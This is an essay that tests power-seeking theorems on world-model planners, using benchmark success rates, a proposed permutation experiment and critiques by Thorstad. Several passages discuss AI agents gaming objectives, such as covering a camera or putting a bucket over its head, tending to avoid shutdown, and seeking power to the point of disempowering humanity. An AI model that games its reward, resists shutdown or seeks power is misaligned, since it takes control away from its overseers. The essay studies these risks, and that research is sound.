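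By the more-than-half criterion, a planner has the same tendency as an ideal chooser if it finds the best outcome more than half the time under every permutation of the objective. Published success rates are averages over many goals. If the average is below one half, the planner must fall below one half on at least one goal and so fails the criterion, but a planner with a higher average can still fail because the average may include goals it almost never reaches.

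### Direct routes and detours

In *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?* (2025), Terver, Yang and colleagues compared CEM with plain gradient descent, Adam, and a planner from the Nevergrad library, all on the same learned world models. The Nevergrad planner samples plans as CEM does but narrows its search more slowly. Each planner received an image of the goal and looked for a plan whose predicted end state was close to it.

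In the maze, Wall and Push-T tasks, a plan covered 30 steps and the agent carried out one plan without replanning. CEM and Nevergrad each simulated 9,000 plans, and the gradient planners made 500 updates by default. In the Meta-World tasks, where a robot arm has to reach a point, CEM and Nevergrad simulated 4,500 plans at a time and replanned every 15 steps. The table gives success rates for the best world model in the study:

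| Task | CEM | Nevergrad | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World: reach a point | 58.2% | 29.3% | 55.3% |
| Meta-World: reach a point past a wall | 41.6% | 21.0% | 39.7% |
| Push-T | 70.2% | 48.0% | 9.0% |
| Maze | 83.9% | 72.7% | 17.7% |
| Wall: two rooms joined by a door | 78.8% | 35.4% | 1.1% |

Plain gradient descent came within 0.1 percentage points of Adam on all five tasks. With another measure of the distance to the goal, both scored 0.0 per cent on Wall.

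Terver and colleagues attribute the pattern to whether greedy progress is enough to reach the goal. In the Meta-World tasks, the arm can mostly keep reducing its distance to the goal, and Adam does nearly as well as CEM. The other three tasks often require a detour, and Adam succeeds far less than half the time on them. CEM still succeeds more than half the time on all three, so it can handle a detour as long as the whole detour fits into one plan.

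The detour tasks most resemble the cases behind the power-seeking interpretation. In the Wall task, the agent can reach the second room only through the door. If set A is the starting room and set B is the larger set of places beyond it, a planner that can't find the door stays in A no matter how valuable the places in B are.

Gradient descent also has problems besides the door. Some goals in the Wall task may be in the starting room, and Terver and colleagues also show an agent that starts near the edge of the image and drifts to the border, where the predicted cost has a local minimum.

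In one Meta-World episode with a simpler world model, CEM failed because the arm was imprecise around the goal, while Nevergrad left the arm stuck against the wall. The benchmark counts both as failures, but for the theorems, a near miss like CEM's may still land in the right set, B. Success rates can therefore understate how often a planner ends up in B.

### Different goals and more chances

The results for gradient descent change completely under another test procedure. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* also compares CEM with Adam, on 50 start-and-goal pairs per task. Both studies include DINO-WM, a 2024 world model that makes its predictions in the vector space of a pretrained image encoder:

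| Task | CEM, one plan | CEM, ten plans | Adam, one plan | Adam, ten plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 81.6% | 92% | 14.8% | 68% |
| Wall | 64.1% | 82% | 0.1% | 80% |
| Push-T | 66.0% | 92% | 8.0% | 76% |

The one-plan figures are from Terver and colleagues, who drew starts and goals at random from the simulator for the maze and Wall tasks. The ten-plan figures are from a study that used goals 25 steps from the start. In that study, the agent executed only the first fifth of each plan before replanning, and Adam's objective also rewarded getting close to the goal along the way. Adam made only 100 updates per plan, a fifth of the number in Terver and colleagues' study, so the higher success rates don't come from a longer search for each plan. The studies differ in too many other ways to attribute the higher rates to any one change.

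With the adversarially retrained world model described earlier, Adam's success rate was 98 per cent in the maze, 96 per cent on Wall and 92 per cent on Push-T. On Reacher, in which a two-jointed arm moves to a target, retraining raised Adam's rate from 42 to 76 per cent, compared with 66 per cent for CEM with the original model. CEM also lost its lead in a test that involved predicting how a person's body would move, with 48 numbers per action. On the longest plans in that test, CEM did worse than Adam even without the retraining.

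So knowing which optimizer a planner uses isn't enough to tell whether it reaches its goal more than half the time. On the Wall task, Adam's success rate is far below one half in one study and far above it in the other, though both used versions of the same world model.

### Goals a hundred steps away

A detour becomes much harder when it doesn't fit into one plan. Zhao and colleagues tested CEM on distant goals, with *LeWorldModel* as the world model and 9,000 simulations per plan. Their own method, GEMS, gives CEM a subgoal 15 steps ahead and learned proposals to start from:

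| Task | Steps to the goal | Test cases | CEM aimed at the final goal | CEM in GEMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 150 | 150 | 68.0% | 94.7% |
| TwoRoom | 100 | 150 | 14.7% | 98.0% |
| Cube | 150 | 400 | 17.8% | 92.8% |
| Push-T | 150 | 150 | 4.7% | 68.4% |
| Meta-World, six tasks | 75–150 | 300 | 0.0% | 54.1% |
| Two cubes | 75–255 | 250 | 0.0% | 17.7% |

Distance alone doesn't explain the failures. Reacher goals are as far away as Cube goals, but CEM still reaches them more than half the time. In Reacher, the arm has no object to pick up and no door to find. On every other task, CEM aimed at the final goal succeeds far less than half the time.

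Allowing more steps doesn't help much either. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the step limit on Cube from 150 to 300, plain CEM's success rate stayed at 17.8 per cent, since extra steps don't help if the agent never picks up the cube.

Better subgoals improve success only up to a point. As a reference, Zhao and colleagues gave the planner images of what an expert had actually reached 15 steps later. Success was 94.0 per cent on Cube and 79.3 per cent on Meta-World, but only 35.6 per cent with two cubes, where bad subgoals can't explain the remaining failures.

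GEMS sometimes uses recorded images as subgoals. These work well for one cube, where the closest image typically has the cube within 0.6 cm of the right place. Two cubes can be arranged in many more ways, so the closest image typically has at least one of them 2.7 cm off. When a set of outcomes is large because it contains many combinations, it is also harder to cover with recorded examples.

Some of CEM's failures may come from how it scores plans. Vesessook and Yang, in *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, point out that a planner usually scores the end of its plan, although it replans before getting there. Scoring the end of the part that the agent executes repaired the results on Push-T and TwoRoom. The Pac-Man that kept waiting in the corridor had the same problem, since its plans were scored on a place it never reached.

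### Plans that work only in the model

A plan that reaches the goal in the world model can also fail in the real world. Planners are prone to this because they search for the plan with the best predicted result, and a prediction can be good because the model is wrong. Researchers call this model exploitation.

*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* measures it as the difference between two distances to the goal:

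$$\Delta = L_{\text{env}}-L_{\text{model}}$$

Here $L_{\text{model}}$ is the squared distance the model predicts for the end of the plan, and $L_{\text{env}}$ is the squared distance after the simulator runs the same plan. In the maze task described earlier, the gap between them grew as gradient descent continued, but it was almost zero for CEM.

Sampling doesn't always prevent the problem. Terver and colleagues show a Nevergrad plan for taking an object out of a bin. The model predicts that the arm will pick up the object, but in the simulator the arm moves to the target without it. If A is the set of outcomes in which the object stays in the bin and B is the set in which it leaves, the planner chooses a plan that is predicted to end in B but ends in A.

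The three-region example shows how small the errors can be. Suppose the model correctly predicts the outcome of every fruit plan and about 95 per cent of ghost plans, but predicts the cherry for 2.5 per cent of ghost plans and the apple for another 2.5 per cent. Because ghost plans are so common, 2.386 per cent of all draws are ghost plans that the model wrongly predicts will lead to the cherry, while only 2.275 per cent are plans that do lead there. The same is true of the apple.

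When random shooting picks a plan that should reach the cherry, Pac-Man gets the cherry only 48.8 per cent of the time. According to the model's predictions, the planner favours fruit in four of the six cases once it draws enough plans, but when the plans are carried out, it favours the ghost in all six, and drawing more plans doesn't change that.

Long plans give errors more room to grow. Terver and colleagues prove a bound for a model that adds an error of at most $\delta$ at each step and multiplies any existing error by at most $\Lambda$. After $H$ steps, the total error is at most

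$$\delta\,\frac{\Lambda^H-1}{\Lambda-1}$$

when $\Lambda$ is not 1. With $\Lambda=1.2$, this is about 10 times $\delta$ after 6 steps and about 1,180 times $\delta$ after 30. In tests by Feng and colleagues, the average squared error of *LeWorldModel* on Push-T was about six times as large over the first 15 predicted steps as over the first 5. Their parallel model roughly halved the error over 15 steps, and they report that it gave CEM the highest success among the models they compared.

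Looking at a model's predictions isn't a reliable way to find such problems. Terver and colleagues found a bug in the training code of V-JEPA-2-AC, a world model for robot arms, and retrained the model without it. The planner's actions were much further from those in recorded demonstrations with the public version than with the retrained one. Yet the two versions' predictions looked very similar when turned into pictures.

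The score can mislead a planner even if the prediction is right. *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* (Hu, Dubost and colleagues, 2026) notes that success in moving an object depends on the object's position and orientation, but distance in a model's vector space may not reflect how close the object is to the goal. The paper reports that changing the geometry of that space improved success with several planners.

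### What an average hides

The Cube results show how an average above one half can conceal failure on a whole class of goals. The best competing planner in the tests by Zhao and colleagues succeeded in 68.8 per cent of cases. But in some cases the robot was already holding the cube at the start, and in the others it had to pick the cube up first:

| Cube test cases | GEMS | Best competing planner |
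|---|---|---|
| Cube already in the gripper | 100.0% | 98.3% |
| Robot must pick up the cube first | 87.9% | 48.4% |
| Robot must pick it up and hold it in mid-air | 54.2% | 33.3% |

The row above includes the mid-air cases, of which there are only 24. No competing planner succeeded more than half the time when the robot had to pick up the cube. These cases are also the most like securing an option, because the robot has to grasp the cube before it can put it anywhere else.

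A high enough average success rate would remove this worry. For an ideal chooser with $n=2$, an average above about 92 per cent guarantees a majority for B, provided that the average weights every objective in the orbit equally. Few of the results here are clearly that high. The 98 per cent for Adam in the maze comes from 49 successes in 50 attempts, and the lower end of its 95 per cent confidence interval is about 90 per cent. The 98.0 per cent for GEMS on TwoRoom comes from 150 cases, and the lower end of its interval is about 94 per cent.

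Even that result doesn't satisfy the condition about equal weights, because the goals came from recorded trajectories. Experimenters also tend to choose goals that their planners have a chance of reaching. In Push-T, Terver and colleagues used only goals that a recorded trajectory had reached within the length of one plan, because their planners didn't solve the task well otherwise. In a kitchen simulator, they replaced the existing pick-and-place tasks with easier ones for the same reason, but CEM still succeeded in only 30.7 per cent of the placing tasks. They also tuned CEM's settings carefully and found that success was very sensitive to them.

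Random goals, as in their maze and Wall tasks, come closer to what the theorems require. But most benchmarks run a planner only once or a few times for each start and goal, which isn't enough to tell whether it reaches that goal more than half the time. In the maze tests by Liu and colleagues, for example, the planner solved many tasks in only some runs.

### A direct test

The experiments in this section give the planner one goal at a time and record whether the planner reaches it. None of them permutes the objective and counts the planner's choices, which would test the tendency that the theorems predict. Such a test could use the same simulators and world models.

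A test could use two rooms joined by a door, with the floor divided into ten regions, two large ones in the starting room (set A) and eight small ones in the other (set B). The regions would be assigned the utilities 1 to 10 in some order. A plan's score would be the utility of the region where the model predicts the agent will end up. This requires a small network that estimates the agent's position from the model's vectors, and Terver and colleagues already train one to check their predictions. For gradient descent, the score would also need to change gradually between regions, because it is constant within each region and provides no gradient there.

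An ideal chooser goes through the door in 80 per cent of the permutations, so $n=4$. There are about 3.6 million permutations, but a random sample of 200 is enough to estimate a share of 80 per cent to within about 6 percentage points. The experimenter should run the planner an odd number of times, say 21, on each sampled permutation, using the same starting position but new random numbers for each run, and then count the permutations in which most runs end in B.

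The count from 21 runs reliably shows whether the planner is more likely to end up in A or B, unless the two chances are close. If the planner has a 75 per cent chance of ending up in B on each run, the probability that most runs end in A is less than 1 per cent. If the chance is 60 per cent, that probability is about 17 per cent.

The whole test takes 4,200 episodes. This is practical, given that Terver and colleagues ran 2,880 episodes for one planner on one task (96 at each of ten stages of training, for each of three copies of their final model).

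For each run, the experimenter should record the region the model predicted and the region where the agent ended up. If the planner favours B in 80 per cent of permutations according to the predictions but in only 30 per cent according to the actual results, errors in the model are causing the gap. Repeating the test with the simulator in place of the world model would show how much of any remaining shortfall comes from the search, and increasing the number of simulated plans would show whether more search removes it. Starting plans, learned proposals and terminal values should stay the same throughout, as they would if an engineer changed only the objective.

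The test also needs a control, because a planner that always heads for the door would favour B in every permutation without using the utilities. The experimenter can redraw the regions so that eight are in the starting room and two are beyond the door. An ideal chooser then goes through the door in 20 per cent of permutations, while a planner that ignores its objective goes through as often as before.

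## Do the objectives given to planners fit the theorems?

The objectives given to planners fit the theorems only in part. Turner and Tadepalli's results for decision rules permute a list of utilities, one for each outcome, but engineers usually give a planner a goal, a distance to a goal, or a weighted sum of costs. Permuting a single goal gives another goal, and a reliable planner ends up in the larger set of outcomes for most goals because most goals are in that set. With distances and weighted costs, permuting the numbers can produce objectives that no engineer would write. The theorems also don't determine which objective an engineer will choose, which is the main point of dispute between their defenders and critics.

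### One goal at a time

The simplest objective gives the goal a utility of 1 and every other outcome 0. Permuting the outcomes can only move the 1, so the orbit has one objective for each possible goal. If every outcome is an acceptable goal, the set of these objectives is closed under permutation.

In the three-region example, the goal can be the ghost, the cherry or the apple. Random shooting favours fruit for two of the three goals if it draws at least 30 plans and keeps the first of any that tie. (It needs 31 with utilities of 10, 5 and 0. Here, a planner that misses its chosen fruit occasionally gets the other one by luck.)

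More generally, a planner that reaches every goal more than half the time favours B exactly when its goal is in B, which hardly needs a theorem. The number of goals for which it favours B becomes informative when the goals in B share a first step. For example, if a floor has two goal regions in the starting room and eight beyond a door, a reliable planner goes through the door for eight of the ten goals.

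Engineers don't choose from every possible goal, though. Turner and Tadepalli allow for this by counting only the admissible members of an orbit. Suppose an engineer takes goal images from recordings that show both regions of the starting room but only one region beyond the door. The count is then two to one in favour of staying in the starting room, although the second room is as large as before. The count also depends on how the engineer lists the goals, since ten photographs of the same spot in different light would count as ten goals.

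### Distance to a goal

Now suppose the score depends on distance. There are five places in a row, and the utility of each is minus its distance from the goal. Goals 4 and 5 mirror goals 2 and 1:

| Goal | Utilities of places 1 to 5 | Objectives in the full orbit | Those that measure distance to a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place 1 | 0, −1, −2, −3, −4 | 120 | Goals 1 and 5 |
| Place 2 | −1, 0, −1, −2, −3 | 60 | Goals 2 and 4 |
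| Place 3 | −2, −1, 0, −1, −2 | 30 | Goal 3 |

The three orbits contain 210 objectives, and only five of them measure the distance to a goal. If the engineer uses only those five, the set isn't closed under permutation, and even a perfect planner can fail definition 3.2. Let A be place 3, where the agent starts, and B the other four places. The planner goes to B for four of the five goals. But the definition requires a majority for B within every orbit, and the last orbit contains only one of the five objectives, the one for goal 3, for which the planner stays in A.

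The theorem doesn't require the parameter to be a list of utilities, so we can avoid this problem by using the goal itself as the parameter. A permutation then replaces one goal with another, and the planner recalculates the distances. All five goals are in one orbit, four swaps redirect the planner away from place 3, and $n$ is 4. This is also closer to what an engineer does when changing a goal image.

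The choice of parameter matters a great deal for gradient-based planners. Suppose there are 101 places in a row and the agent starts in the middle. Set A contains the 11 places within five steps of the start, and set B contains the other 90. A simple stand-in for gradient descent is a planner that looks at the two neighbouring places, moves to the better one if it beats the current place, and otherwise stops.

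If the utilities measure distance to a goal, this planner always reaches the goal, so it favours B for 90 of the 101 goals. Now give the places 101 different utilities and permute them freely. The planner finds the best place in only about 3.8 per cent of permutations, because it usually stops at a small peak near the start. To leave A on the right, it has to climb six times in a row. This means that the utilities of the start and the next six places must rise in order, and the first place on the right must also beat the first on the left. Only 2 of the $8!$ orderings of these eight places satisfy both conditions. Counting both directions, the planner reaches B in

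$$\frac{2\times 2}{8!}=\frac{1}{10{,}080}$$

of all permutations. The same planner therefore favours B by about eight to one across goals and A by about ten thousand to one across permutations.

Random shooting doesn't have this difficulty, because its search doesn't depend on how the scores of neighbouring plans compare. The cross-entropy method has it to some extent, as the ten-junction problem showed.

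### Weighted costs

An engineer may also combine several weighted terms, such as time, energy and progress. A permutation then reassigns only the weights. Turner and Tadepalli consider a version of Montezuma's Revenge that rewards four kinds of item, which allows at most 24 permutations, however many screens the player could reach.

The number of outcomes in B may then make no difference. Suppose a delivery robot can stay at its dock (set A) or go to any of a thousand addresses (set B). Its objective rewards saving time, saving energy and making a delivery. Staying earns the first two rewards, and going to any address earns the third. If the weights are 1, 2 and 4 in some order, the robot goes out only when delivery has the weight 4, which happens in two of the six permutations. If the weights are 3, 4 and 5, it never goes out. Adding another thousand addresses would not change either result,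 because every address earns the same reward.

The signs of the weights matter too. Turner and Tadepalli assume that every item has a positive value, so the player never wants to finish with no items. If all four values were negative, the player would do best with no items, and no permutation would give it a reason to leave the first room. This matters for robots because many cost terms are penalties, and permuting penalties never turns one into a reward.

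Weights also depend on units. Suppose an objective penalizes distance by 1 per metre and energy by 0.01 per joule. Swapping the weights gives a very different objective. But if the engineer writes the original objective with distance in centimetres, both weights are 0.01, so swapping them changes nothing and the orbit has only one member. A count of permutations therefore means little until someone has decided how to scale the terms.

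### Infinitely many outcomes

Most robots can end up in infinitely many positions, so counting positions gives no useful comparison between sets of them. Suppose set A contains the positions from 0 to 2 metres along a track and set B contains those from 2 to 10 metres. Both sets have equally many points, because stretching A matches its points one to one with those of B.

We can replace the count with a measure $\mu$, such as the length of a range of goals. The inequality in definition 3.2 becomes

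$$\mu\{\theta: f(B\mid\theta)>f(A\mid\theta)\}\;\ge\;n\,\mu\{\theta: f(B\mid\theta)<f(A\mid\theta)\}$$

Turner and Tadepalli don't state this version, but their proof of theorem 3.6 carries over to it. Let $O_A$ and $O_B$ be the sets of objectives that favour A and B. If each of $n$ maps sends $O_A$ to a part of $O_B$ without changing its measure, and those parts don't overlap, then $O_B$ has at least $n$ times the measure of $O_A$. On the track, a reliable planner favours B for 8 of the 10 metres of possible goals and A for the other 2, so the ratio is four to one.

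Someone still has to choose the measure. Suppose a robot arm can reach any point in a disc, A is the part within half the disc's radius of the centre, and B is the rest. Measured by area, A has a quarter of the goals and B has three quarters. If goals are instead chosen by picking a distance from the centre uniformly and then a direction, A and B each get half. Measuring volume in a world model's vector space could give a third answer, and neither the planner nor the robot determines which measure is right.

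A measure over objectives can also exclude the rough ones that permutations create. Suppose a robot on a circular track receives a smooth random utility function with a single best point, and rotating a function around the track doesn't change how likely it is. The best point is then equally likely to be anywhere, so if B covers 80 per cent of the track, it contains that point 80 per cent of the time. Gradient ascent may still stop at a lower peak, but smooth functions have fewer of these than freely permuted ones.

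### From most objectives to actual ones

All these counts give every objective equal weight, but Turner and Tadepalli think the counts are still relevant to the AI systems people will build. A useful general agent must be able to do many different tasks, which suggests that people can redirect it. They speculate that algorithms often seem impressive because they are retargetable, and they expect more impressive algorithms to be more retargetable. A planner that accepts any goal image fits this description, as long as it can reach the goals.

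A mistake in specifying the objective could also lead to harm. Suppose the intended outcome is in A and most outcomes in B are harmful. When theorem A.13 applies, at least $n$ permuted utility functions lead to B for each one that leads to A, so someone who picked one at random would probably choose badly. Making the agent less ambitious wouldn't help if it still chose by expected utility, since the theorem covers satisficers as well as maximizers.

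Thorstad objects that we can learn little from permutations about how an agent will behave, or even about how it might easily have behaved. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have had the swapped values. Adding blackmail and murder to his options greatly increases the number of permutations that favour a crime but does little to increase the chance that he will commit one.

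He criticizes the theorem about optimal policies in the 2021 version of Turner and colleagues' paper, though he expects many of his remarks to apply to its successors. This remark does, because the later definitions still count permutations.

The best reply is that the theorems support a prediction when we know nothing about which outcome will get which utility. For most of its decision rules, Proposition A.11 also holds when the parameter is a probability distribution over utility functions. If every permutation leaves that distribution unchanged, its orbit has only one member, so the proposition implies that B is at least as likely as A. But such ignorance is a strong assumption to make about an objective that an engineer wrote for a purpose.

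Explicit objectives weaken another part of Thorstad's case. He agrees that it is easy to see how goals could go badly wrong if people had to write them as simple formulas, but replies that advanced systems may not need such formulas because language models already understand a good deal about what people mean. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer sooner, it refused on moral grounds.

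A planner that minimizes the distance between two vectors has no such understanding. In one of Thorstad's own examples, an agent rewarded for having few visibly dry tomatoes learned to put a bucket over its head. A planner that scores predicted camera images could similarly choose to cover the camera if its world model predicted that doing so would give a good score.

Even so, mistakes in an objective are rarely random permutations. Suppose an engineer wants the robot to go to one of the two regions in the starting room. If a software bug replaces that goal with one of the other nine at random, the new goal is beyond the door eight times out of nine. If the engineer instead mistypes a coordinate by a few centimetres, the robot probably stays in the starting room, which counting goals would not predict.

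Turner and Tadepalli cite Turner's 2022 argument that rewards change a network during training but don't ensure that the trained network tries to maximize reward. This is a serious problem for inferring a trained agent's goals from its reward function. It matters less for a planner, which compares plans directly by their scores, but it still applies to any reward-trained policy network that suggests where the planner should search.

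### From useful power to catastrophe

Even if most objectives favoured the larger set, the argument for catastrophic risk would need more. Thorstad separates three claims that people often run together:

- Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of agents would probably pursue power.
- They would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity.

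The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because agents usually care about more than one thing. Thorstad could use more money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. The risk argument depends on the third claim, which is stronger still.

Thorstad thinks the theorem about optimal policies mainly supports a different claim, that agents tend to avoid being shut down. This could explain why people might fail to stop an AI that was already trying to disempower them, but not why the AI would try. One could argue that an agent needs resources to keep its options open and would take them from people. Thorstad answers that disempowering people might also close off options, for instance by leaving fewer others to interact with.

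Turner and Tadepalli don't say they have proved the third claim. They write that their results don't show people will build unaligned agents that seek power over the world, and they list cases where the results give no cause for concern, such as an AI that shares human interests.

The bank example is less convincing for a simple planner. If the objective contains only the distance to a goal, it has no term that penalizes damage, so the planner will knock over a vase on the way if that gives a slightly better score. But adding a term for what the robot should avoid can reverse this tendency.

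In the proposed test with ten regions and utilities from 1 to 10, an ideal chooser goes through the door in 80 per cent of permutations. Now subtract 4.5 from the score of any plan that uses the door. The chooser goes through only if the best region beyond the door is worth at least 5 more than the best one in the starting room. That happens when both regions in the starting room have utilities of 5 or less, so the share falls to

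$$\binom{5}{2}\Big/\binom{10}{2}=\frac{10}{45}\approx 22\%$$

The penalty stays at the door when the utilities of the regions move, so the symmetry condition no longer holds.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* suggests that if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, such an aversion to power is no more likely than an attraction to it, so the general tendency might still hold. But an engineer who wrote the penalty does know something about the agent's preferences. The harder task is to find a penalty that covers every undesirable way of gaining power.

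### When power predicts a choice

Some of the critics' concerns arise because "power" and "most goals" are vague. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* defines both precisely for agents that maximize expected utility. Its model is an agent with a random utility function. Permuting the outcomes doesn't change the probabilities of utility functions, no range of utility functions has zero probability, and the agent almost certainly cares about some outcomes more than others.

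One option then gives more power than another if it allows everything the other allows and more. A random agent is more likely to choose the more powerful option. If that option expands the agent's possibilities in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose it. This partly answers Thorstad, because it gives a clear sense in which power is useful for most goals. But real options can rarely be ranked this way, because most choices open some possibilities and close others.

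The paper proves that no notion of power can rank every pair of options and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. In its proof, an agent chooses between two options with four possible outcomes. The first lets it rule out one outcome and get each of the other three with probability 1/3. The second lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2 and get each of the others with probability 1/6.

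| Agent's utilities | First option | Second option | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One outcome worth 0, the rest worth 1 | 1 | 5/6 | First |
| One outcome worth 1, the rest worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 | Second |

An easily pleased agent wants to avoid the one bad outcome, while a hard-to-please agent wants the one good outcome. The more likely choice depends on which kind of agent is more common, and symmetry doesn't determine that.

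This objection is weaker for planners because we often know what kind of objective they have. A planner with a single goal corresponds to the second row, so it takes the second option no matter which outcome is its goal.

But knowing the kind of objective doesn't always produce a ranking. The next example isn't from the paper. Suppose a planner has one of Pac-Man's three outcomes as its goal, and its options lead to them with these probabilities:

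| Option | Ghost | Cherry | Apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 |

Between options 1 and 2, the planner chooses 2 for two of the three goals. Between 2 and 3, it chooses 3 for two goals, and between 3 and 1, it chooses 1 for two goals. These majority choices form a cycle, so no ranking of the options by power can predict all three.

The example also contradicts Proposition 3 of *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, which says that if relabelling the outcomes turns one option into another, a random agent is equally likely to choose either. Relabelling turns option 1 into option 2, yet the planner prefers option 2 for twice as many goals. The paper also requires every range of utility functions to have some probability, but giving the other utility functions a tiny probability hardly changes the result. The proposition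 holds for a swap, which undoes itself when repeated, but turning option 1 into option 2 requires cycling all three labels. Turner and Tadepalli avoid the problem by defining copies of a set using only permutations that undo themselves.

Power better predicts what an agent will do when the agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, which *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* defines as the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Most agents would find this tempting unless they already had good prospects or would have to give up too much in the attempt. Suppose a planner can reach its goal 60 per cent of the time, or it can gamble on an action that either ruins its chances or lets it achieve any goal for certain. It should gamble if the risk of ruin is below 40 per cent. If it could already reach its goal 95 per cent of the time, it should accept a risk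 of at most 5 per cent. The paper suggests that power would predict much less in a world where many agents limit one another and seeking power is risky.

An agent can have absolute power in this sense without disempowering anyone. In the paper's example, friends order a pizza together, and each would accept any toppings another suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Similarly, a planner that can reliably reach every region of a simulated floor has absolute power over where it ends up. Power becomes a source of conflict when agents want different things and won't give way. The paper leaves open when seeking power in such cases would mean disempowering others, and it doesn't argue that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random.
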